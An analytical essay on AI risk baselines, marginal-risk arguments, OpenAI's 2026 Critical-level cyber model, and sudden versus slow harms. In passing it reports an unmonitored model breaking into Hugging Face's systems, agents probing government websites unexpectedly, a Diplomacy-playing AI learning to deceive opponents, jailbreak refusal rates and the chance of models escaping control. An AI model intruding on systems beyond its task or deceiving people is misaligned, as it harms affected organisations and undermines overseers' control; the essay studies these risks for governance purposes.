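OpenAI avoids a moving baseline in some of its capability thresholds by naming a year. A model reaches the High level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. It reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* kept the 2021 comparison for biological and chemical weapons.

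Suppose 10 percent of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and each new model raises that figure by three percentage points. No model makes much difference compared with its predecessor, but by the fifth model the success rate has reached 25 percent. If every model is compared with the tools of 2021, a company can't dismiss a model's help on the ground that last year's model gave nearly as much.

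Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has similar comparison points. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, it suggests measuring how much a model helps relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For automated research, one test is whether AI progress has reached twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI contributed much. If the rate of progress rose by 30 percent a year, it would never double from one year to the next, but after three years it would be 2.2 times the original rate.

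Measuring a model against the tools of a fixed year, such as 2021, also has drawbacks. It is hard to limit a comparison group to those tools, because people have since learned things from chatbots and ordinary search engines now show AI-written answers. The comparison also ignores better defences. If laboratories that sell DNA became much better at refusing dangerous orders, the real risk might fall while the model's advantage over 2021 tools continued to grow.

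The main limitation is that OpenAI uses the fixed 2021 comparison only to decide whether a model counts as High. The marginal-risk clause then affects how OpenAI responds, so OpenAI could correctly classify a model as High and still weaken its safeguards because a competitor's model was also High.

Updates to existing models may also escape assessment. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". It doesn't specify whether the increase is measured from the last update or from the last model OpenAI fully tested. Several small updates could therefore add up to a significant increase without a new assessment, though only until the next frontier model.

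### The current rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic deals with this last problem better. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report covering all the models it has released. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. Because the comparison is with analysed models rather than the last release, small increases in capability add up until they trigger an analysis.

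Anthropic's policy on competitors, however, is broader than OpenAI's. OpenAI's clause concerns only the level of safeguards, whereas under Anthropic's policy marginal risk can help to justify going ahead at all. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic changed this in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

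In return, Anthropic has to disclose more. For each threat, it must analyse the absolute risk, which is the total remaining after its protections, and acknowledge when this is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to continue, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors', what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and chooses some of its directors.

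These rules make it much harder for the total risk to rise unnoticed, though they don't stop it from rising. A reader could compare five years of reports and see whether the absolute risk had gone up, provided Anthropic described it in comparable terms each time.

Google DeepMind's clause mainly concerns security. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, the company could adjust its recommended protections if a model's capabilities weren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Google DeepMind (2025) later updated its announcement of that version to say that the framework would also have "tracked capability levels" in certain domains from April 17, 2026.

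### If the same ability is available elsewhere

The argument for assessing marginal risk is that a company achieves little by refusing to explain how to make a weapon if a terrorist can download another model that explains it. The company's safeguards also block some legitimate biologists and take staff away from other safety work. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, accepts that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible. Marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk, and other industries use it. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

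They object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. A company also has to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and if it overestimates the capabilities or overlooks some safeguards, it may weaken its own safeguards without good reason.

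Even with perfect information, the defence works for misuse only if attackers know about the unsafe model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by combining it with another. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers, and 50 of them get help from a freely available model without safeguards. Five other companies then remove their safeguards one after another, and each company's model reaches a tenth of the attackers who still have no help. The first company's model helps five more attackers, and the fifth company's helps about three more. Each company could describe its contribution as small, but together they raise the number of attackers with help from 50 to about 70, an increase of roughly 40 percent.

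If all 100 attackers had already been using the free model, the five companies would have added no attackers (unless some gained by combining models), and the defence would have been right. So the strength of the defence depends on facts about attackers that a company can seldom check.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who dies of cancer after jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine can truthfully claim that its own precautions wouldn't have saved the worker, because the other four would still have caused the cancer. Each mine's marginal contribution is therefore zero, though some courts would hold all five liable. Adding up the marginal risks would not reveal this harm, so somebody has to assess the total directly.

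For accidents, the number of people exposed matters more. Suppose a chatbot makes one in 10,000 users seriously ill by encouraging their delusions. If a second company drops its protections, it exposes its own users as well. Loss of control is similar. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, two such models could double the risk. With twenty independent models, each as safe as the first, the chance of at least one escape would be about 18 percent. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline wouldn't reveal this increase, because it comes from the number of models.

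The defence is stronger for the displacement of office workers, since if one developer held back, its customers would mostly go to competitors. But every developer can use this argument, so it is a better reason for a common rule than for each company to do nothing. Williams and colleagues call the gradual version of this problem a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which reasonable-looking decisions accumulate. They think it is more likely if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

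### How people get used to rising risk

A written baseline doesn't help if the people using it gradually change their idea of what is normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had expected the rings to take no damage from hot gas, but found erosion on one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They ran tests, concluded that a ring could survive more damage than this, and accepted the erosion. When later flights came back with worse damage, they found reasons to accept that too.

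Vaughan found that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules and didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each decision was reasonable compared with the previous one, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. NASA claimed a "safety factor of three" because one ring had eroded only a third of the way to failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design had allowed for no erosion.

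The safe flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had a 4 percent chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38 percent of the time.

AI companies could make the same mistake by treating a series of releases without a catastrophe as proof that their safeguards work. Their inference would be even weaker than NASA's, because each new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't. But there is little evidence that this is happening. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level before finishing the framework update it had expected to complete first. But it also required stronger safeguards for the model, so this doesn't look much like people getting used to danger. Anthropic's retreat from its original commitment to pause isn't a clear case either, because the company announced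 the change and gave its reasons, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied hardly noticed how much their standards had shifted.

The public may adjust quickly as well. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States to measure how much people posted about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and time of year. People commented less on unusual temperatures once they had experienced them for several years. The researchers estimated that people base their idea of normal weather on roughly two to eight years earlier. If the baseline moves this fast, people could notice almost no warming through the century, even as temperatures keep rising.

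People had stopped remarking on the extreme temperatures, but the tone of their posts suggested that the weather still made them just as unhappy. This is probably the study's most applicable finding for AI, where a fall in complaints likewise wouldn't prove that a harm has gone away. The estimate of two to eight years doesn't apply, because AI changes much faster than the climate. Professional risk assessment also differs greatly from posting about the weather. An assessor with written records can look up what was normal in 2021, although someone still has to decide that the old figure matters.

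The way assessors present a trend may affect how seriously people take it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a town's winter temperatures over many years, and showed others only whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both sets of data reflected the same warming. People who saw the lake data judged the impact of climate change to be about 0.4 standard deviations greater, a moderate effect. Further experiments and modelling suggested that this was because the lake data gave the impression of a sudden shift, although the warming was gradual.

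A capability threshold also gives yes-or-no data, but it can hide gradual change. The lake record showed such change because the lake froze in most early winters and few later ones. A company that reports only whether a model has reached a threshold may write "no" for three years while the model's ability climbs, and then "yes" once. A list of fixed tasks would be closer to the lake data. For example, a company could report every year whether its best model can find a new flaw in hospital software without help, take over a small company's network, or take over a bank's network. Readers would see the answers change one by one.

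Nobody should rely on such a list alone, because the sudden shift that Liu and colleagues' participants saw was an illusion. The list could make people overreact to a modest change, and a company could choose tasks that made its models look safer or more impressive than they were. Publishing the underlying scores next to the list, with the same tasks and starting year each time, would let readers check the direction and size of the trend.

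## What happened when a foreseen, rising risk arrived?

Cyberattack capability is the best test so far of whether tracking a known, worsening hazard leads to earlier action. Developers can measure it, and OpenAI wrote down in 2025 what it would do at each level. In 2026, OpenAI's models crossed both of the company's thresholds, and AI-assisted attacks on governments and companies rose that autumn. The results are mixed because OpenAI slowed down and tightened its security, but attackers didn't need its most capable model.

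### From High to Critical

In April 2025, OpenAI defined two cybersecurity thresholds for its models, High and Critical. A model would reach High if it removed existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It would reach Critical if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or could plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks in this area.

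*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, called the High threshold vague and said the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". Less than seventeen months later, OpenAI announced that a model had reached the Critical threshold.

There were several warnings before that. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, according to Bloomberg (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The British government's tests showed that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every five months. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months (Martin, 2026).

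OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) came out on August 7, the day after the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. The new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI also said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework so that one document would cover safeguards both during training and after release.

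On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks.

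OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards good enough for release. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, a large improvement on GPT‑5.6 Sol's 59 percent. Even so, if attempts were independent, someone who made twenty would succeed at least once about 83 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers to look for abuse and treats accounts it considers risky more strictly. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

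OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11. Later that month, it paused training of its latest models because its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the second pause in three months. By mid-November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

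### What OpenAI had planned for Critical

OpenAI's actions only partly match what it had written in April 2025.

| Plan in April 2025 | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold | Tightened controls on August 7, more than three weeks before designating Astra as Critical |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite on August 18, designated Astra under the old version on September 1, and does not appear to have published a new version by early December |
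| At Critical, halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level | Paused much of the work on Astra, continued the parts that met its new controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28 |
| Reduce the risk of severe harm during development as well as after release | Added isolation, monitoring and alignment training, then paused again in September |

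OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule about halting. It hadn't yet designated Astra as Critical when it restricted the work in August, and by September 1 it had new security requirements in place. But some training of Astra continued between those dates, so the halt was only partial. Outsiders can't check whether the new requirements amount to a proper standard, because OpenAI has described them only in general terms.

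The original framework, from December 2023, was worded more strictly. It allowed OpenAI to develop a model further only if the model's risk was "high" or lower after safeguards. The difference may be small in practice, since OpenAI would also have decided whether its own safeguards had lowered the risk enough.

The more serious shortfall was in preparation. OpenAI had almost sixteen months between publishing the thresholds and finding that Astra might be Critical. In that time it built safeguards for High, strengthened them with each release from February onward, and later extended them to Astra. But it was still defining security requirements for its most capable models in the summer of 2026. Detailed safeguards are hard to design for a model that doesn't exist yet, and a standard written in 2025 might have been wrong, but OpenAI itself had expected to update the framework in time.

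The thresholds don't fully explain the slowdown, either. OpenAI began the two-week pause after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, so this sudden shock may have changed the company's behaviour as much as the rising scores did. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Safeguards that depend on a capability estimate will come too late if the estimate is too low.

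It is also unclear how much OpenAI's internal reorganisation affected this work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that the newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk.

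### Faster and cheaper, but not new

On November 3, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, and the Linux kernel project alone had fixed over a thousand in a month. But Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited these kinds of flaws.

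Three weeks later, the agency announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements don't contradict each other, since they are about slightly different things, but they suggest that officials took about two months to recognise the trend and describe it in public.

The NCSC found that AI had made attackers faster, more persistent and able to work at a larger scale and at lower cost. It attributed this largely to freely available attack software. Attackers combined this software with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers, and exploited no new weaknesses.

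On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. (The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither agency published a total, so nobody outside government can tell how large the rise was.

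Attacks can do much more harm without using new methods. Suppose an attacker has £100,000 to spend and one organisation in fifty has failed to fix a well-known flaw. At £1,000 per attempt, the attacker can try 100 organisations and will break into about two. If AI lowers the cost to £50 per attempt, the same budget pays for 2,000 attempts and leads to about 40 break-ins, although the flaw and the attacker's skill haven't changed.

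OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm. It justified its High threshold in 2025 on the grounds that automation could end up "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". For Critical, it was more concerned about novel operations against well-defended systems, and the British and American warnings don't describe a wave of those. The harm that arrived in 2026 was therefore mostly the kind OpenAI associated with its lower threshold, and much of it came through models OpenAI didn't control.

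If the weaknesses are old, familiar defences still work, and organisations can do a lot to protect themselves by installing updates and controlling who has access to their systems. Before the autumn, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovered hidden flaws (The Record). Organisations that took this advice should have been better protected, though there are no published figures comparing them with those that didn't.

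### One company's thresholds

When a risk crosses a company's threshold, only that company has to respond. While OpenAI was holding back training in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since it has its own policy and different models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that agreement might be hard to reach.

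Commercial developers can at least control who uses their models. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Banned users can buy access from a reseller, but the developer can look for those accounts too. Once someone downloads an open model, its developer can't ban them or see what they do with it.

Attack software is just as hard to withdraw once released. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of security news, describes an open-source tool for testing defences, which criminals were misusing within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub no longer carried the original copy after October 8, but the tool kept spreading. A later count found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet, and about 90 percent of them had first appeared after that date. Some belonged to legitimate researchers, and people still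 chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

Developers of open models therefore have to act before release, for example by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data. Every copy of the model then lacks that knowledge, whereas account bans and monitoring work only on the developer's own servers. But someone with enough skill and computing power could still add the knowledge by training the model on attack material.

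OpenAI's restrictions may still have been worthwhile if they gave defenders time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI can give defenders an advantage before the same offensive abilities become widely available. If open models reach Astra's level in, say, nine months, limiting Astra's strongest features to trusted testers gives software makers that long to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. How much this helps depends on how quickly everyone else installs the fixes, and a hospital that takes a year to update its systems would gain nothing.

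There may be little time to respond. In December, the British NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned about the progress of frontier models. OpenAI had launched GPT‑6 Cyber on November 5, which it presents as an advance in cybersecurity agents (OpenAI's *Safety*). Defenders need such models, but each release makes working safeguards more important.

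### Why other slow risks may be harder to manage

The thresholds did help with cyber capability. OpenAI could run a test, compare the result with a written definition and restrict the model the next day. Without the framework, it might have paused anyway after the summer's break-in, but it would have had less reason to treat Astra differently from its other models. When a capability can be measured, a company has a chance to act before its own model does serious harm. The British and American warnings show that this isn't enough to control the hazard as a whole.

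Many other slow-moving risks are harder to detect and to stop. No laboratory test would show that people were losing influence over their government, and no company could prevent it by pausing a single training run. Effects on jobs are an intermediate case. Payroll records can reveal a trend, but one developer couldn't reverse it by holding back a model.

A slow social harm may not produce an alarming incident. Cybersecurity had one in the summer of 2026, when the damage was still limited, and OpenAI changed its practices within weeks. If dependence on AI makes doctors slightly worse at their jobs every year, there may never be a comparable incident. Paul Christiano had a similar fear, that no medium-sized failure would come in time to alarm people.

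Slower risks may leave years to prepare instead of months. They also lack criminals looking for ways around each safeguard, although companies that profit from people's dependence might resist attempts to reduce it. But OpenAI still hadn't updated its framework when Astra arrived, even though it had defined the Critical threshold itself, could test for it and had more than a year's notice. A government facing a vaguer risk over twenty years could easily use the extra time to postpone the work.

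## Should sudden catastrophes come first?

Postponing work on slow-moving risks can also be a deliberate choice. Tom Davidson would leave much of it until the problems are easier to understand. OpenAI gives its closest attention only to risks it can measure, and defenders of short lists point to the shortage of specialists. Together, these views make an argument for dealing with sudden catastrophes first:

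1. A sudden catastrophe leaves no time to correct mistakes, so the safeguards have to be ready beforehand.
2. People can notice a slow harm and correct it while it is still small.
3. Developers can test a model for the abilities behind a sudden catastrophe, but not for effects that take years to appear.
4. Specialists, money and political attention are limited, so work on slow harms leaves less for preparing against catastrophes.

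The argument depends most on the claim that people correct slow harms in time, and history gives only limited support for it.

### Preparing for rare, extreme events

Kolt (2023), a legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* for acting before an extreme event. Prevention can be much cheaper than repair, it keeps other choices open, and compensation cannot undo some harms. In one of his examples, attackers exploit a flaw in AI systems that control aviation infrastructure. The attack is at least as bad as September 11 and leads to a devastating international conflict. A law that only made the developer pay damages would be useless by then.

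Kolt recommends that regulators try to anticipate large-scale harm and use several unrelated kinds of rule, in case one fails. Kolt also recommends that they use methods that can keep up as AI systems multiply, and that they test new rules by experiment. For example, a regulator could offer randomly chosen groups different rewards for finding flaws in AI systems, then plant some flaws and see which groups find them. When regulators compare costs and benefits, Kolt thinks they should give worst cases more weight.

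This is a good argument for having safeguards ready early, but it applies to slow harms as well as sudden ones. Kolt's "black swans" include AI systems that subtly change the values of millions of people and biased text generators that deepen political divisions, both of which could take years. His reasons for acting early apply to any harm that is hard or impossible to reverse.

For worst cases, Kolt draws on Cass Sunstein's discussion of the maximin rule, which tells regulators to "choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome". Sunstein thinks this is usually a poor guide to public policy, but a useful one when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The rule takes no account of speed. Suppose a sudden catastrophe and a slow, permanent one would each cost 1,000 units if nobody prepared, and spending the whole budget on either would cut its cost to 100. A government that spent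 everything on the sudden catastrophe would still face a worst case of 1,000, from the slow one. If splitting the budget cut each cost to 400, maximin would favour the split. (If half a budget achieved nothing, every choice would have the same worst case and the rule couldn't help.)

The damage from sudden events also isn't always permanent. Kolt mentions the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to American shares losing about a trillion dollars in value. Nobody could have intervened thoughtfully in those few minutes, but most prices recovered the same day, and regulators then introduced trading halts for individual shares. Preparation matters most when a harm is both too fast to stop and too severe to reverse, as an engineered pandemic might be.

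### Do people correct slow harms in time?

People sometimes notice a gradual loss of skill and reverse it easily. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars, then brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Bringing it back was easy partly because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and could help.

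*Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection that Harremoës, Gee and colleagues edited for the European Environment Agency, covers cases that went less well, as does a second volume from 2013. Two of the worst, asbestos and leaded petrol, make a useful comparison with the response to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer.

| Hazard | First warning | Early response | Effective action | Delay |
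|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | Dust rules in 1931, poorly enforced | Ban adopted in 1998 | 100 years |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1922 | Voluntary limit in 1926 | Phase-out from the 1970s, complete in 1995 | About 50 years to start, 73 to finish |
| CFCs | 1974 | US ban in aerosols in 1978 | Montreal Protocol in 1987 | 13 years |

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes how little followed. In 1906, a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the last survivor of ten people in his workroom, and nobody checked the claim. The government introduced dust controls in 1931, after its inspectors found lung disease in 66 percent of people who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. By 1968, there had been only two prosecutions under those rules.

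Lung cancer caused by asbestos takes about 20 to 25 years to appear, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40. By the time a study confirmed the danger, factories had usually reduced the dust. Their owners could then say that the new conditions were safe, and nobody could prove otherwise for another 20 years or more. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

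AI could have a worse version of this problem because the products change quickly. A British medical student who starts in 2027 and uses AI throughout training may not become a senior hospital doctor until about 2042. If doctors trained this way turn out to be less able to work without AI, developers can truthfully reply that the software used in that training disappeared years ago.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, although scientists already widely accepted its link with mesothelioma in 1965. Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands which estimated that a ban in 1965 would have prevented about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases of disease. Greenpeace is a campaigning group, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the number was bound to be large because the disease appears 40 years after exposure. Even a ban in 1965 would have come too late for thousands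 of people who were already going to fall ill.

Leaded petrol shows how a profitable product can weaken the institutions that might correct its harms. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee report that the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service about leaded petrol in 1922. Three years later, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that it would be almost everywhere before the public and the government noticed. A government committee studied 252 workers for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it insisted that research continue because longer exposure might reveal harm.

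The Public Health Service never did that research. For the next 40 years, General Motors and the company that made the lead additive conducted and paid for all the studies. Their leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that lead in the body was natural and couldn't be very harmful. Once almost everyone uses AI, researchers could make a similar mistake if they look for its effects by comparing heavy users with light users.

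The correction worked well when it finally came. The average American child's blood lead level fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. But most of the effects on children whom lead had already harmed were permanent.

The response to CFCs was much faster. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* dates the American ban on CFCs in aerosols to 1978, four years after Molina and Rowland's warning. IGSD's *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* presents the 1987 Montreal Protocol as a direct response to that warning. The Open University points out that governments agreed to the treaty before anyone had evidence linking the ozone hole to CFCs, and without definite examples of harm to people or ecosystems.

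The discovery of the ozone hole was partly luck. Joe Farman, whose team reported it in 1985, later credited "good fortune rather than good judgement" (Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*). The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* adds that scientists found the hole while doing research for another purpose. It is also unclear how much the discovery sped up the negotiations, since some negotiators thought it made little difference.

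The availability of substitutes doesn't fully explain the contrast, because leaded petrol also had a substitute. General Motors' chemist praised petrol blended with alcohol in 1921, before the company invested in lead. A more important difference is that independent scientists studied CFCs from the start, whereas industry controlled the research on lead. Even so, scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until about 2066.

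These cases can't show how often people correct slow harms, because the editors chose hazards that turned out to be real and were acted on late. A fair count would also include false alarms and problems that people fixed early. The cases do show that noticing a harm isn't enough. Correction comes too late if the remedy takes longer than the time left before the harm occurs, as it did for workers who had already breathed in asbestos. Correction may also fail if the people who profit from the harm control the evidence. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar fear about companies that replace human workers. The gap between the spread of technology and the policy response may also be growing. In 2013, the European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* reported that technology was spreading faster than in 2001, while policy was responding more slowly to complex problems.

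Waiting for clear damage before acting is an especially poor rule when harm grows exponentially. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ofer Malcai and Michal Shur-Ofry, who studied the response to COVID-19 and argue that strict measures can be easier to justify early in an outbreak, when the harm is least visible, than later, when much of it has already happened. For AI, this supports early action only where there is reason to expect exponential growth, as with cyberattack capability. It may not apply to the use of AI at work, which might level off.

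### Why slow harms are easy to miss

A company can check in a few weeks whether a model will help to make a weapon. This makes it tempting to treat the risks that fit into those few weeks as the important ones. Li and colleagues support their trajectory neglect thesis, that safety work underestimates harms from long use, with three reasons:

- Salience: a disaster is easy to picture, and an assessor can copy a dangerous answer and show it to colleagues. A slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves nothing as clear to inspect.
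- Attribution: it is hard to separate the effects of a chatbot from the reasons people turned to it.
- Measurement: a tester can score the same dangerous request again and again. To study long use, researchers must choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time, and people may react in different ways.

All three are convincing reasons why a serious slow harm could escape notice, but they aren't evidence that any particular slow harm is serious, because a trivial or nonexistent harm would also be hard to picture, attribute and measure. Li and colleagues accept this. They claim only that slow risks may be "less visible without being less significant", not that they are worse than sudden ones or equally severe.

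The thesis is more useful as a warning about what a reassuring test can show. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a chatbot makes some users seriously dependent. A short test would detect this problem 10 percent of the time, a long study would detect it 90 percent of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If the short test finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 18 percent. If the long study finds nothing, it falls to about 2 percent. A company that treated the two results alike would be far too confident after the short test.

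It is less clear that slow harms get too little attention overall. Newspapers and politicians often talk about AI taking jobs and about children who confide in chatbots. In 2023, Kolt complained that society put significant resources into well-documented harms such as biased algorithms and far fewer into the largest risks, which is nearly the opposite of Li and colleagues' complaint. Both complaints can be fair. Kolt was writing about the laws and proposals of 2023, and the frontier safety rules that followed concentrate on catastrophes. Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with how safety assessments judge a product. Which kind of risk is neglected can change within a few years, so neglect is a poor basis for a permanent ranking.

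Tests for sudden risks are also less complete than the argument for putting those risks first requires. Kolt notes that researchers observe only the abilities they test for, and that an AI system trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy unexpectedly learned to deceive its opponents. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. And developers can test part of a slow risk, the chatbot's own behaviour, before release. Li and colleagues suggest varying the order in which a simulated user reveals personal details, adding pauses between sessions, switching memory on and off, and checking whether the chatbot grows more certain about an unresolved question.

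### How to divide limited attention

A company's leaders can consider only so many risks before a release, and a legislature may pass only one major AI law in several years. But work on sudden catastrophes doesn't always compete with work on slow-moving risks, because the two can require different experts. A virologist who tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons would be little use in a study of loneliness, and a government statistician who measures youth employment couldn't do the virologist's job.

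Where sudden catastrophes and slow harms do compete, putting catastrophes first could mean giving them more people than slow harms or giving them everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation has 100 researchers, and that four times as many people on a problem prevent twice as much harm. If work on catastrophes is three times as effective as work on slow harms for the same number of people, assigning all 100 to catastrophes might prevent 30 units of harm. Moving ten of them to slow harms, which is the best split under these assumptions, would prevent about 28.5 units from catastrophes and 3.2 from slow harms, or 31.6 in total (the parts are rounded).

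This assumes that each extra researcher adds less than the one before. If a containment system needs 100 engineers and fails completely with 90, all 100 should work on it. Some security work may be like this, but the work of a whole company or government probably is not. The case for leaving all work on slow risks until later is therefore weak, even if catastrophes deserve most of the money. A few people could start collecting baselines now, while some hospitals and schools still use little AI.

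For the other risks, a government would do better to set priorities by how soon work has to begin and whether anyone could undo the damage than by how suddenly the harm would arrive. By those criteria, safeguards against a model that could help start a pandemic come very early. So does measuring how well people work without AI, because nobody can collect 2026 data later. A tax to compensate displaced workers can probably wait for better evidence, since a government could introduce one within a year or two of seeing a clear need.

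### Who should assess a risk that many companies create?

Suppose hospitals buy AI products from six developers, medical schools teach doctors to use them, and the doctors gradually lose skills after using them. Nobody could trace the loss to any one developer.

Kolt uses AI coding tools to explain why developers have little reason to deal with harms like this. If a tool introduces a security flaw, much of the damage falls on people who use the finished software and have never heard of the tool. They may find it hard to prove who was responsible, since the engineer who failed to check the code may also be at fault. Each person may lose too little to sue, and the total could be more than the developer can pay. Suppose a safeguard costs £20 million and would prevent £100 million of such losses. If the developer expects lawsuits over those losses to cost it only £5 million, it has no financial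 reason to pay for the safeguard, even though the safeguard would prevent losses worth five times its cost.

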